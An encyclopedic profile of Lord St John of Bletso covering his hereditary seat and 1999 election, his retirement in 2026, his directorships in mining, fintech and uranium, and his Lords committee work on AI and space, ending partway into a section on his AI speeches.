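# Lord St John of Bletso: seat in the Lords, business interests and views on AI

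## Succession to the barony, education, and his seat in the House of Lords

Anthony St John, the 22nd Baron St John of Bletso, is a British hereditary peer, lawyer and businessman. He was born on 16 May 1957 and sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, from 1978 to 2026. He belonged to no party. He served on the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. He is also a company director, and Consolidate's *Lord St John of Bletso* lists registered interests that include posts at firms that handle foreign-exchange payments and the safekeeping of digital assets.

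Until 1999 an inherited title normally carried a seat in the Lords. When a peer died, his heir took the title and, once aged 21, could sit in the House as a hereditary peer without election or appointment. He was called there by a writ of summons, a document issued in the monarch's name. A life peer is appointed, and the title dies with its holder. The Life Peerages Act of 30 April 1958 made these appointments possible and, as UK Parliament notes, first opened the House to women. Both kinds of peer may sit as crossbenchers, who belong to no party and take no party's instructions on how to vote. St John was a crossbencher throughout his time in the Lords.

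### The succession and its dates

His father, Andrew St John, had emigrated to South Africa and inherited the barony from a kinsman. Hansard (1977), the official report of parliamentary debates, records that Andrew first sat in the Lords on 18 May 1977. The title passed to his only son, Anthony, on 11 February 1978, the date given in Hansard's *Mr Anthony St John*.

Sources differ on when he joined the House of Lords. UK Parliament's career page dates his membership from 8 June 1978. Wikipedia's *Anthony St John, 22nd Baron St John of Bletso* says he took his seat in 1979, although its summary box starts his membership in February 1978. In his last speech in the House, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Spring Forecast Statement* (2026), he said that he was "just 21" when his father died and that he joined six months before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister. She took office in May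 1979, so he would have joined around November 1978.

St John was 20 when he succeeded in February 1978, three months short of his twenty-first birthday, so his memory of his age is slightly out. He may be thinking of when he joined the Lords, by which time he was 21. His age also suggests why his membership began four months after his succession. A standing order of 22 May 1685, which still appears in UK Parliament's *Public business 2025* (2025), forbids any lord under 21 to sit. The rule was in force at the time. In Hansard (1976), Lord Napier and Ettrick complained that a peer between 18 and 21 could neither vote in a general election nor sit in the Lords, and the government replied that any review of the standing order was for the House itself. St John turned 21 on 16 May 1978, and his official membership began 23 days later. No source links the delay to the rule, but this seems the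 best explanation.

His time in the Lords may therefore have begun in June 1978, late 1978 or 1979. The official date, 8 June 1978, may be when he became entitled to attend, and the later dates when he first did. Under a rule reproduced in UK Parliament (2025), peers who sat by descent had no ceremony of introduction, so his first appearance would not have been marked by one. For most purposes, 8 June 1978 is the best date to use because it is the only exact one and agrees with the official calculation of his length of service.

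### Education and legal qualification

St John grew up in South Africa. He went to school at Bishops Diocesan College and then to the University of Cape Town, the University of South Africa and the London School of Economics. Sources agree on these institutions but not on his degrees. Wikipedia lists a Bachelor of Arts and a Bachelor of Science from Cape Town, then a Bachelor of Laws from the University of South Africa. *Lord St John*, a company-directory profile on The Org, lists the second Cape Town degree as a Bachelor of Social Science in psychology and the law degree as a BProc. The Org's list is more specific and probably more accurate, since someone copying "BSocSc" could easily shorten it to "BSc".

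Both sources list a Master of Laws from the London School of Economics, and Wikipedia's article places it after he entered the Lords. AFSIC's *Lord Anthony St John 2017 Speaker*, a biography from the organisers of an African investment conference, describes the degree as a master's in shipping law at London University, of which the School is a part. None of the three gives a year. He told the House in 1986 that he had spent 1982 and 1983 in England, so he could have taken the course then.

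Sources also differ on what kind of lawyer he is. Wikipedia's article calls him a solicitor. AFSIC's biography says he qualified as a solicitor in South Africa, while *The Rt. Hon. Lord St. John of Bletso*, from Alexandra Rose, a charity where he is a trustee emeritus, says he qualified there as an attorney. These are very likely two names for the same qualification. South Africa divides its legal profession into attorneys and advocates, roughly as England does into solicitors and barristers, and a British audience would expect the word "solicitor". His BProc supports this reading, as it was the South African degree for people who meant to practise as attorneys.

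These profiles support describing him as a "South African attorney", but none mentions admission as a solicitor in England and Wales. They are all short biographies of the kind that the subject or his office usually supplies, so a professional roll would be stronger evidence.

### Why he joined

In his farewell speech, St John said he had joined the Lords "more out of curiosity than desire". He said his main reason was to speak about South Africa and its neighbours, and to petition for the release of Nelson Mandela, the anti-apartheid leader then in prison.

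He gave this account of his motives 48 years later, so it deserves some caution, but a debate he opened on 30 April 1986 supports it, at least for the mid-1980s. He asked what political arrangements the British government wanted to see in South Africa, and Hansard (1986) records that he began by telling the House he had lived there all his life. Apart from the two years in England, he had therefore spent his first eight years as a member of the Lords living in South Africa.

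He said he opposed the South African government and its racial policies, though he thought much foreign criticism of the country was too simple. He set out four requirements for peace. The government should abolish what remained of apartheid, above all the Group Areas Act, which dictated where people of each race could live. It should release Mandela, and it should negotiate with opposition leaders, including Mandela's movement, the African National Congress. The country also needed a bill of rights that protected minorities.

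Mandela's release was therefore one part of a programme of gradual change, and St John questioned whether even his release and the full repeal of the apartheid laws would end the violence in the townships. He opposed economic sanctions as counterproductive. He said that he would not support the state of emergency, but also that imposing it temporarily had helped.

Lord Chelwood, a Conservative, agreed with St John about sanctions. Lord Hatch of Lusby, who spoke next, welcomed St John as the authentic voice of the South African liberal but disputed his argument. Hatch said that St John had started by dividing the population into ethnic groups, although the African National Congress and its allies cut across them. He also said that repealing the apartheid laws would not be enough, because a deeply discriminatory system had existed for two centuries before the word "apartheid" was coined.

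Lord St John remained interested in southern Africa. His charity biography lists him as vice-chairman of the all-party parliamentary group on South Africa, an informal body of members from both Houses. In a November 2023 debate listed under the Ministry of Defence, he devoted his remarks to the challenges facing southern Africa, as Parallel Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso* (2023) shows.

### The 1999 election

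According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, section 1 of the House of Lords Act 1999 ended membership by inheritance, and section 2 exempted 90 hereditary peers and the holders of two ceremonial offices, the Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain. These members, up to 92 in all, are called excepted hereditary peers. Another 667 lost their seats, according to Garland (2017), a briefing for the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns against hereditary membership.

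The House chose the 90 in two rounds. On 27 and 28 October 1999, members from all sides elected 15 hereditary peers ready to serve as deputy speakers or in other offices. Hansard (1999) records 631 valid ballots and lists the winners, who do not include St John. He won his place in the second round, on 3 and 4 November, when the hereditary peers of each party or group chose a fixed number of their own.

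The Clerk of the Parliaments, the senior official of the House, read out the results, which survive in Hansard's *hereditary peers elections*:

| Group | Valid ballots | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 17 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 20 | 3 |
| Crossbench | 105 | 28 |
| Conservative | 204 | 42 |

St John received 81 votes and came third among the crossbenchers, behind Baroness Darcy de Knayth with 85 and Lord Freyberg with 82. The last successful candidate, the Earl of Rosslyn, had 45.

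Each voter could choose many candidates. The 28 winners received 1,779 votes from 105 ballots, or about 17 per ballot, so a vote for St John only placed him on a long list of choices. Still, 77 per cent of the crossbenchers who cast a valid ballot voted for him, and he received 36 more votes than the last winner. The voters were his colleagues, most of whom would lose their own seats within days.

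He kept his title and his place on the crossbenches, but from 11 November 1999 he sat by virtue of this election and no longer by descent alone. He never had to stand again, because sitting excepted peers kept their seats when a by-election was held to replace one who had died or, in later years, retired. In March 2026, six of the 28 crossbenchers elected in 1999 were still in the Lords: St John, Freyberg, Rosslyn, Viscount Brookeborough, the Earl of Erroll and Lord Greenway.

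### How the seat ended

Keir Starmer's Labour government introduced a bill in September 2024 to remove the remaining hereditary peers from the House of Lords, as its manifesto had promised. By then the House had agreed to pause the by-elections. The bill finished its passage through the Lords on 10 March 2026, when 85 excepted hereditary peers held seats, 31 of them crossbenchers. It received royal assent on 18 March as the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 and took effect at the end of the parliamentary session on 29 April. These dates and numbers come from a House of Lords Library briefing.

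St John gave his last speech on 17 March, the day before royal assent, in a debate on the Chancellor's spring forecast. Most of it was about the economy and artificial intelligence. He briefly explained why he was leaving, saying that after "health challenges" the previous year he had decided that "time was up", and that he looked forward to spending more time in Africa. He did not mention the bill and ended with thanks and a goodbye in Xhosa, one of South Africa's languages.

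He retired on 27 March under section 1 of the House of Lords Reform Act 2014, which lets a peer resign from the House permanently by written notice. The Lord Speaker, Lord Forsyth of Drumlean, announced this to the House on 13 April, in a statement reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Retirements of Members* (2026). Although St John legally resigned, the 2026 Act would have removed him 33 days later, so the timing may have been deliberate even if his stated reason is true. Three other hereditary peers retired between the passing of the Act and the end of the session: Lord Trefgarne on the same day as him, the Earl of Lytton a day later and the Earl of Liverpool on 17 April.

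The Library gives his length of service as 47 years and 9 months, which matches a start on 8 June 1978. Eleven of the 85 had served longer, including three crossbenchers. He keeps the barony, which never depended on membership of the House.

The government gave life peerages to three other sitting hereditary members in December 2025 and to another 26 in a list published on 12 May 2026, which allowed them to stay in the House. It did so partly because the Conservative opposition and the crossbenchers had argued that they relied on these members' experience. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House, explained in Westminster Brief's *Introductions* (2026) that the recipients could carry on sitting without a full introduction ceremony. Ten of the 31 crossbenchers received a life peerage. St John was not among them; the only note beside his name in the Library's table, updated on 23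 July 2026, is the date of his retirement.

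## Career in law and finance, and registered business interests

St John qualified as an attorney but has spent most of his career in finance and on company boards. His earliest known employer was the oil company Shell, where he worked in internal audit and as legal counsel, according to a profile by Kruger Cowne, a speakers' agency. He then reportedly analysed oil companies at County NatWest, the investment-banking arm of National Westminster Bank. Neither Kruger Cowne's profile nor the shorter ones by AFSIC, The Org and Alexandra Rose mention this job, so it is the least certain of his early posts.

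He then spent 15 years in the City of London with the American investment bank Merrill Lynch, working in equity research and sales, according to Kruger Cowne. He left for Globix, a data-centre company listed on Nasdaq. AFSIC and The Org call him managing director of Globix Europe, while Kruger Cowne calls him "a Managing Director of Globix Corporation", the parent company. He probably ran the European business, and the second title seems to be a loose description of the same job. All three profiles describe Globix as the third-largest data-centre business of its time, without giving the year or specifying whether the ranking covers Europe or the world.

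None of the profiles dates these jobs, but he was still living in South Africa in April 1986. If he moved to London after that, his 15 years at Merrill Lynch would have ended in 2001 at the earliest, and he would have joined Globix then or later. These dates are rough, because the 15-year figure may be rounded or include other City jobs. AFSIC's and The Org's profiles match almost word for word, so they are best counted as one source.

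### Company boards

His directorships overlapped with these jobs. According to Alexandra Rose's profile, he was non-executive chairman of OCRA Worldwide from 1993, responsible for the group's strategy. (A non-executive sits on the board but does not run the company day to day.) OCRA, short for Overseas Company Registration Agents, formed and administered companies for clients. He had probably left by 10 November 2014, because OCRA is missing from his entry in that day's edition of the House of Lords' *Register of Lords' Interests*, the public list of members' outside interests.

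The 2014 edition lists the advisory board of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, among his paid posts. AFSIC's 2017 profile describes this as a past post that lasted four years, so he must have joined between late 2010 and 2013. He left at least five years before the bank failed in March 2023.

He joined the board of Strand Hanson, which gives financial advice on natural resources in Africa, in April 2014 and was its chairman by 2017. AFSIC also calls him chairman of Integrated Diagnostics Holdings, a London-listed company that owns medical laboratories in North Africa. The *Register of Lords' Interests* from about mid-November 2021 lists him only as a director of the company. Both descriptions may be right, since a chairman is also a director, or he may have given up the chair in between.

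He also had a consultancy, African Business Solutions. The 2014 edition describes it as part-owned by him and lists its clients as a certification firm, an oil-logistics trader and a company with infrastructure projects in Africa. By 2021 its only client was a renewable-energy fund.

His best-documented post is as chairman of Yellow Cake, a Jersey company whose shares trade on AIM, the London market for smaller companies. Yellow Cake buys uranium oxide, rather than mining it, and stores it in Canada and France, so that investors can profit from a rise in the uranium price by owning its shares. Its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), which St John introduces, puts its holding on 31 March 2026 at 23.1 million pounds (lb) of uranium oxide, or about 14 per cent of the world's production in 2025. Until the end of 2027, the company may buy up to $100 million of uranium a year from Kazatomprom, the Kazakh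 company that is the largest producer.

Its results follow the uranium price. The price rose by 30 per cent in the year to March 2026, and the company made a profit of $419.5 million after tax, compared with a loss of $469.2 million the year before. Its chief executive, Andre Liebenberg, expects data centres for artificial intelligence to increase demand for nuclear power.

Yellow Cake's *Governance* page lists St John as chairman of the nomination committee, which oversees appointments to the board, and as a member of the committee that sets executive pay. Shareholders vote on his re-appointment at the annual meeting. The results for four years come from Yellow Cake (2022), Yellow Cake's *Results of 2023 Annual General Meeting* (2023), Yellow Cake (2024) and Yellow Cake (2025):

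| Meeting | For | Against | Share of voting rights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 45.4% |
| September 2023 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% |
| September 2024 | 92.7% | 7.3% | 49.5% |
| September 2025 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 54.2% |

The percentages for and against count only the votes cast. In 2023, for example, his 93.0 per cent came from holders of about 43 per cent of all voting rights. The other six directors received between 97.6 and 99.6 per cent that year. The company gave no reason for the votes against St John, but it said that 27.6 per cent of votes went against the annual report because a firm that advises shareholders had objected to the terms of the company's long-term incentive awards.

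### How the register works

Members of the Lords must register paid work, directorships, large shareholdings and other interests that people might think influence them in Parliament. The November 2021 edition sorted these into ten categories:

1. Directorships
2. Other paid work
3. Companies over which the member has significant control
4. Shareholdings
5. Land and property
6. Sponsorship, such as a secretary whom someone else pays
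7. Overseas visits
8. Gifts and hospitality
9. Miscellaneous financial interests
10. Non-financial interests, including unpaid directorships, advisory posts, public offices and charity work

Some categories have a threshold. Members' entries in that edition mention £1,000 a year for media work and £300 a year for hospitality.

The register's category headings change over time, so a category number means little without the date of the edition. In 2014 the third category was for clients whom a member advised. The present register starts with "Remunerated employment etc." and puts shareholdings second, as another peer's entry shows in UK Parliament's *Lord Farmer*.

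When an interest ends, its entry stays in the register for a time, marked "interest ceased" with a date. The ended interests in the 2021 edition go back about a year, which suggests that such entries are removed after roughly twelve months. Tracing a career therefore requires several editions.

The register usually omits how much a member earned, and none of St John's entries in the 2014 and 2021 editions gives a sum. Consolidate, a website that copies the register, lists his "Total Earnings" as £0 but classes some of his posts as paid. The zero must mean that the register gave no amounts to add up.

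The heading "non-financial" can also be misleading. In 2021 St John listed three advisory posts there, and he held share options for all three. These are rights to buy shares at a set price, so he could have made money if the companies did well, even though at least two of the posts were unpaid.

A member who speaks on a subject in which he has a relevant interest must declare it at the time, even if it is already on the register. On 4 March 2021 St John opened a speech on the space industry with the words "I declare my interests as disclosed in the register", according to Parallel Parliament. He then argued that Britain should support firms that design and build satellites as well as those that launch them. That declaration did not name a company, but the register shows that he was then a director of Tyvak Orbital Networks, a satellite business. His directorship ended on 21 March, and he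 became an adviser to the company.

The duty to declare interests also covers written questions to the government. According to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), the symbol [I] marks questions where the member has declared an interest, which readers can look up on Parliament's website. Members declared interests in 97 written questions in 2025.

### Fintech and digital assets

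Several of his later posts were in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, or in fintech, the use of technology to provide financial services such as payments or currency exchange. The dates below come from Consolidate, except the date of the Qredo advisory post, which is in the 2021 official edition.

| Post | Registered | Marked as ceased |
|---|---|---|
| Qredo, advisory board member | By November 2021 | Not known |
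| Institute for Emerging Technologies and Social Impact, advisory board member | 10 March 2022 | 21 April 2023 |
| Dream and Nota, adviser | 10 March 2022 | 21 April 2023 |
| Qredo Foundation, director | 9 May 2023 | 20 May 2024 |
| Qredo Finance/Services, director | 9 May 2023 | 20 May 2024 |
| Kabili Holdings, director | 18 March 2025 | No date given |

Consolidate classes St John's role at the Institute for Emerging Technologies and Social Impact, a think-tank, as paid. His unpaid work for Dream and Nota concerned "mental health NFTs". An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique, tradable record on a blockchain, a database shared by many computers. It usually represents a digital item such as a picture or a piece of music. St John advised on pledges to charity and on raising awareness in the mental health and music sectors, so the tokens were probably meant to raise money or attention for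 mental health. Kabili Holdings provides foreign exchange and payment services.

Qredo was a London company that offered digital-asset custody. Anyone who knows the private key to a cryptocurrency holding, a long secret number, can spend it, so custody means keeping that key safe. Qredo used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of the key and approve payments together without ever putting the whole key in one place. A thief who breaks into one computer gets nothing usable. The company raised $80 million in a 2022 funding round led by the investment firm 10T Holdings, and PYMNTS's *Digital Asset Manager Qredo Raises $80M* put its total funding for the previous twelve months at $120 million.

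Qredo spent heavily on technology and grew to more than 220 staff, but the cryptocurrency market was weak and its product did not attract enough customers, a source told The Block, a digital-asset news site. By November 2023, Qredo had about six months of money left. Investors led by 10T removed its co-founder and chief executive, Anthony Foy, and lent the company money. The Block reported that Qredo's chief operating officer, Josh Goodbody, had resigned and moved to the Qredo Foundation, where St John was then a registered director.

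The rescue did not last, and Qredo Ltd went into administration, a form of insolvency in which outside specialists take over a company. The buyers' announcement in ITDigest's *Fusion Labs Announces Acquisition of QREDO* gives the date as 1 February 2024. 10T and a partner firm bought much of the business through a new company, Fusion Laboratories, and another 44 people lost their jobs, according to The Block's *Qredo enters administration following partial acquisition by Dan Tapiero's 10T and 1RT* (2024). That August the new owners were about to relaunch the business as Zenrock, according to CoinDesk's *Zenrock Aims to Calm Users' DeFi Wobbles With Decentralized Custody Offering* (2024). St John's registered directorships were at the Qredo Foundation and Qredo Finance/Services, not at Qredo Ltd itself.

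His posts there have an end date of 20 May 2024, more than three months after the administration began. This may be the day he updated his entry rather than the day he left. An unrelated post advising on renewable energy has the same end date, and three other interests, including the think-tank and the NFT project, are all listed as ending on 21 April 2023. So many separate roles are unlikely to have ended on the same two days.

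### Counting his interests

Consolidate counts 98 registered interests for St John, but this does not mean that he held 98 posts, as its 20 most recent rows, from August 2020 to March 2025, show.

Four of the rows are for his two Qredo directorships. Each directorship is listed twice, once dated 9 May 2023 with an end date and once dated 12 May 2023 without one, so the rows conflict on whether he had left. Someone probably amended the entries after three days, and the website kept both versions but updated only one. Another two rows are for African Business Solutions, one because he controlled the company and the other because he owned shares in it.

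Eight of the 20 rows have an end date, including two of the four Qredo rows. Of the other 12, two are for Qredo, two are for his own consultancy, and eight are for other posts. He may still have held those eight posts, as well as his role at the consultancy. The eight include posts at the Mauritian transport company Airport Holdings, the marine contractor Gulf Marine Services and Kabili, and an advisory role with the betting company Betway in Africa.

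The official editions are better for judging what kind of business he did. Leaving out charities and interests already marked as ceased, his entry had 11 business and advisory posts in November 2014 and 28 in November 2021. Some posts belong to more than one field:

| Field | 2014 (11 posts) | 2021 (28 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech and blockchain finance | 0 | 5 |
| Mining and natural resources | 3 | 3 |
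| Shipping and marine services | 0 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 0 | 2 |
| African business | 4 | 7 |

African business was the largest of these fields in both years. Mining and natural resources changed little. Strand Hanson appears in both editions, while Yellow Cake and the exploration company Guinea Mineral Sands replaced a mining-technology firm and a resources investment trust. The shipping post was with Gulf Marine Services, which operates self-propelled lift boats.

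Fintech rose from none of his posts to almost a fifth, but most of this work was advisory. Only one of the five fintech posts, a directorship at the Mauritian payments firm Choice International, was among the 14 in the paid categories. The others were with Qredo, the blockchain firm Shyft Network, a mobile-payments company for Africans without bank accounts, and a committee advising the financial regulator of Mauritius. He later became a director at Qredo and then Kabili. Of the 11 posts that Consolidate dates after November 2021, three were in fintech and none in mining or shipping.

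### Posts he still holds

St John no longer has to register his interests because he has left the Lords. Company documents are now the best evidence of his business roles, and the clearest example is Yellow Cake. In July 2026, Yellow Cake's *Notice of Annual General Meeting 2026* (2026) listed him as an independent non-executive director and chairman of the board. He very probably still held the post late in the year, since shareholders had re-appointed him by large majorities at each of the four previous meetings.

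It is less certain whether he still holds his other posts. Consolidate's copy gives no end date for Kabili, Gulf Marine Services or Airport Holdings, but the Qredo entries show that a missing end date does not prove he stayed. Kruger Cowne's undated profile calls him "currently" chairman of Strand Hanson and Integrated Diagnostics, but it still describes him as a member of the House of Lords, so it may well be out of date on these posts too.

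## Committee work on technology in the House of Lords

St John did much of his parliamentary work on technology in select committees, small groups of members that the House appoints to study and report on a subject it sets. A committee invites written evidence and questions chosen witnesses, usually in public. At a hearing on robot ethics on 17 October 2017, which St John attended, the chairman told the witnesses that the session was being broadcast live, that they would receive a transcript to correct, and that they could send in more written evidence afterwards, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2017).

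When the inquiry ends, the members agree and publish a report. The government then has two months to respond, according to the House of Lords' *How can the UK be a winner in the new global space* (2025), and the House holds a debate. But ministers replied 12 days late to the report on artificial intelligence that St John helped to produce, and almost four weeks late to the one on space.

A committee's report lists its members but does not show who suggested or opposed each recommendation. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records that Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who chaired the AI committee, praised its members for achieving "such a high degree of unanimity". St John's membership shows that he shared responsibility for the conclusions, but not that he proposed any of them. The transcripts of hearings and his own speeches are better evidence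 of what he thought.

### His committees

UK Parliament lists six of his memberships, all from 2008 onwards. TheyWorkForYou, a website that republishes parliamentary data, has three earlier ones as well:

| Committee | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| EU Sub-Committee A | 28 October 1996 | 20 November 2003 |
| Library and Computers Sub-Committee | 5 June 1997 | 11 November 1999 |
| EU Sub-Committee B (energy, transport and the single market) | 8 December 2003 | 30 October 2007 |
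| Information Committee | 11 December 2008 | 15 May 2013 |
| Communications Committee | 25 November 2009 | 14 May 2014 |
| Information Committee | 8 June 2015 | 31 August 2016 |
| Artificial Intelligence Committee | 29 June 2017 | 13 March 2018 |
| Joint Committee on the Draft Registration of Overseas Entities Bill | 25 February 2019 | 18 July 2019 |
| UK Engagement with Space Committee | 6 March 2025 | 20 October 2025 |

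Between October 1996 and August 2016, he sat on a committee for all but a little over two years. The Library and Computers Sub-Committee and the Information Committee dealt with services for the House itself, so serving on them is weak evidence of his views on technology policy. The Communications Committee, now the Communications and Digital Committee, examined the media and communications industries.

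The 2019 joint committee of both Houses examined a draft bill requiring foreign companies and other entities that hold UK property to disclose their owners. St John had relevant experience from chairing OCRA, the company-formation business. Parliament eventually set up a register of these owners through the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022.

### The artificial intelligence committee

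The House set up the 13-member AI committee in June 2017 to study what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. By the end of the year, the committee had received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018). The company ASI Data Science also taught its members to program a neural network, a type of software that learns from examples.

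Committee members visited Google's AI company, DeepMind, in September 2017. In November they spent a day in Cambridge, where they met staff at Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups and academics who study the future of AI. They also visited the BBC and held a round-table discussion with companies at techUK, a trade association.

St John later told the House that the committee had also visited the Alan Turing Institute, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*. The committee's list of visits does not include it, although two researchers connected with the institute gave oral evidence. He may have been thinking of those hearings, or of an unlisted informal visit.

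His only declared interest in the inquiry was a non-executive directorship of Cognosec, a cybersecurity company. At a hearing on 28 November 2017, he asked whether quantum computing might be the next big opportunity to deal with cyber threats, remarking that the question was "slightly beyond my pay grade". The House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* reproduces the hearing.

Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, replied that quantum computers could themselves be a threat. Much of today's encryption is secure because ordinary computers take too long to split very large numbers into their prime factors. A quantum computer could do this much faster and so break the encryption. Hankin thought the danger was several years away and said researchers were already developing encryption methods that did not depend on factorisation.

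The chairman then remarked that St John was "well ahead of the pack here, as always". This was partly a courtesy, but St John had raised quantum computing, which neither witness had mentioned. His emphasis was wrong, though, since he had presented it as a remedy and Hankin described it mainly as a risk.

### What the committee recommended

The committee sent its report to be printed on 13 March 2018, the day St John's membership ended, and published it on 16 April. The report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, contained 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations. The members thought Britain could be among the world leaders in AI, given its universities, start-ups and legal and financial expertise.

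The committee concentrated on narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, was one of its first witnesses, but it saw "little to no progress" towards general AI, which could do most intellectual work a person can. It considered the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane". That judgement quickly became outdated. In his last speech, in March 2026, St John said that no one on the committee had had any idea how AI would affect people's lives (Hansard, *Spring Forecast Statement Debate*, 2026).

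The best-known proposal was a code of conduct that companies and public bodies could adopt voluntarily. The committee suggested five principles for it:

1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. AI systems should be intelligible and fair.
3. No one should use AI to reduce the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
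5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

An outside body could check whether organisations kept to the code, and in serious cases withdraw its seal of approval. The code would have no legal force at first but might become the basis for regulation. The committee opposed a general AI law at that stage, preferring to leave each industry to its existing regulator.

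The principles were broad, and a company could not fulfil all of them. The right to education, for example, depends mainly on the government. The fifth principle went further than the committee's recommendation on weapons. Read literally, it would rule out any weapon that chose and attacked human targets by itself, but the committee asked only that Britain bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with other countries' within eight months.

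The committee also recommended a growth fund for small and medium-sized AI firms. It thought that British start-ups could find early funding but not enough money to expand, and that some looked abroad for it. It asked the government to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund at the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, for companies in which AI was a substantial part of the business, but did not say how large that part should be. Public Finance's *Government ‘must invest’ for UK to become AI world leader* (2018) led with this proposal.

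Many of the other recommendations were about data and jobs. The committee wanted:

- people to have a say in data trusts, which are arrangements for organisations to share data under agreed rules;
- the competition authority to review whether large technology companies were monopolising data;
- new tools to test whether training data represented the whole population;
- industry to match government funding for adult retraining;
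- the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to consider who is liable when an AI system causes harm; and
- a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical framework.

### What became of the recommendations

The government published its response on 28 June 2018. Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) described it as supportive, and ministers agreed with much of what the committee had said about data. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) committed to considering how data trusts could represent the people whose data they held. It also supported making more public data available. The government had already announced a review of how to extend the Open Banking approach, which lets customers share their bank data with other firms, to other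 markets.

It is hard to tell how much of this the committee achieved, because the government had announced several of the relevant policies and institutions in its industrial strategy of November 2017, while the committee was still hearing witnesses. In its response, the government often cited work already under way.

Ministers were more cautious about the committee's proposal that industry develop a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI was making important decisions about them. The government said it would raise the matter with its planned AI Council, a group of outside advisers, but that for the time being each business could decide whether and how to inform its customers. It noted that the Data Protection Act 2018 already gave people rights over fully automated decisions, including the right to challenge them.

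The committee and the government disagreed more clearly about explanations. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a full explanation of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, the many-layered systems behind much of the recent progress in AI. Ministers replied that too much emphasis on transparency might deter development and that, for deep learning, transparency could be prohibitively difficult. The committee had also acknowledged the technical difficulty, but it was willing to delay a system until someone solved the problem, whereas the government wanted to weigh the lack of transparency against the system's benefits.

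St John returned to the growth fund in a debate in May 2022, when he reminded the minister of the recommendation and asked what the government was doing to support small AI firms, according to Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*. His question suggests he did not think the government had met the recommendation.

### The 2020 follow-up

The Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' select committees, returned to the report in 2020. It held three evidence sessions on 14 October, the first follow-up of this kind to a special inquiry, according to UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020). Special inquiry committees study one subject and then close. The witnesses included the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, who had also appeared before the original committee, and two government ministers.

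St John was one of five former members of the AI committee who attended the Liaison Committee as guests. The House of Lords' *Decisions Document* (2020) notes that they attended only to hear evidence. As a guest, he was not formally responsible for the Liaison Committee's report.

That report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out on 18 December. Its main criticism was that the government needed to better coordinate its AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government. It also found a clear consensus that ethical AI was the only sustainable way forward. The report said the government should therefore stop deciding what the ethical principles were and work out how to apply them when people develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020). This was partly a comment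 on the 2018 report, which had focused heavily on principles.

The UK government replied on 22 February 2021 in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. It welcomed the favourable findings and said it took the warning about complacency seriously. The House did not debate the follow-up report until 25 May 2022, 17 months after it was published.

### The space committee

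St John's last committee, on UK engagement with space, started work in March 2025 under Baroness Ashton of Upholland, a Labour peer. Clement-Jones was also a member. St John declared no relevant interests, according to the House of Lords' *Declaration of Interests* (2025). His earlier connection with the satellite company Tyvak had presumably ended by then.

The committee published *The Space Economy: Act Now or Lose Out* on 4 November 2025. Its main finding was that Britain had ambitious plans for space but was not carrying them out. The national space strategy of 2021 and the documents that followed it had no detailed, costed plans for delivery, and they risked spreading money too thinly. The committee did not want another strategy. As the House of Lords Library summarises, it recommended that the government:

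- appoint a minister for space to work across the science and defence departments;
- give priority to technology with both military and commercial uses;
- buy more from British space companies, instead of relying on research grants, so that private investors would follow; and
- set up a taskforce to deal with the shortage of skilled workers.

The government responded on 30 January 2026. It promised funded delivery plans for a focused range of capabilities, which addressed the main criticism, at least in principle. It also said that merging the UK Space Agency into the science department would bring decisions closer to ministers. In March it chose four areas for priority funding, including satellite communications and the servicing of spacecraft in orbit.

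St John had hoped to make his farewell speech in the debate on this report, but the House did not find time for the debate until 9 July 2026, more than three months after he retired. Ashton told the House that she was sorry he had missed it and sent him the committee's good wishes, as Hansard's *The Space Economy (UK Engagement with Space Committee Report)* (2026) records.

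## What he said about artificial intelligence in the Lords

St John made his main statements on AI and the technology sector in six speeches between November 2018 and March 2026, and in five short questions to ministers in 2025 and early 2026. He wanted Britain to adopt AI faster, preferred light regulation and did not believe that AI threatened human survival. His views on jobs changed the most.

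### Adoption in public services and business

On 19 November 2018, in the debate on his committee's report, St John spoke mainly about the uses of AI, especially in the National Health Service. According to Hansard, he complained that the NHS had no central database and kept most of its data in unconnected "silos". He said this separation had once made sense for security, but modern uses of data required organisations to see and combine their records. He said AI could then help to detect disease, manage chronic conditions and reduce the cost of processing data by hand. He accepted that the NHS must follow privacy rules strictly, but he did not explain how it could combine its records without making a single breach more damaging.

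Joining up data takes skilled people, and he asked how the education department planned to train more data scientists. In May 2022 he was still worried about a shortage and wanted more AI apprenticeships, according to Hansard.

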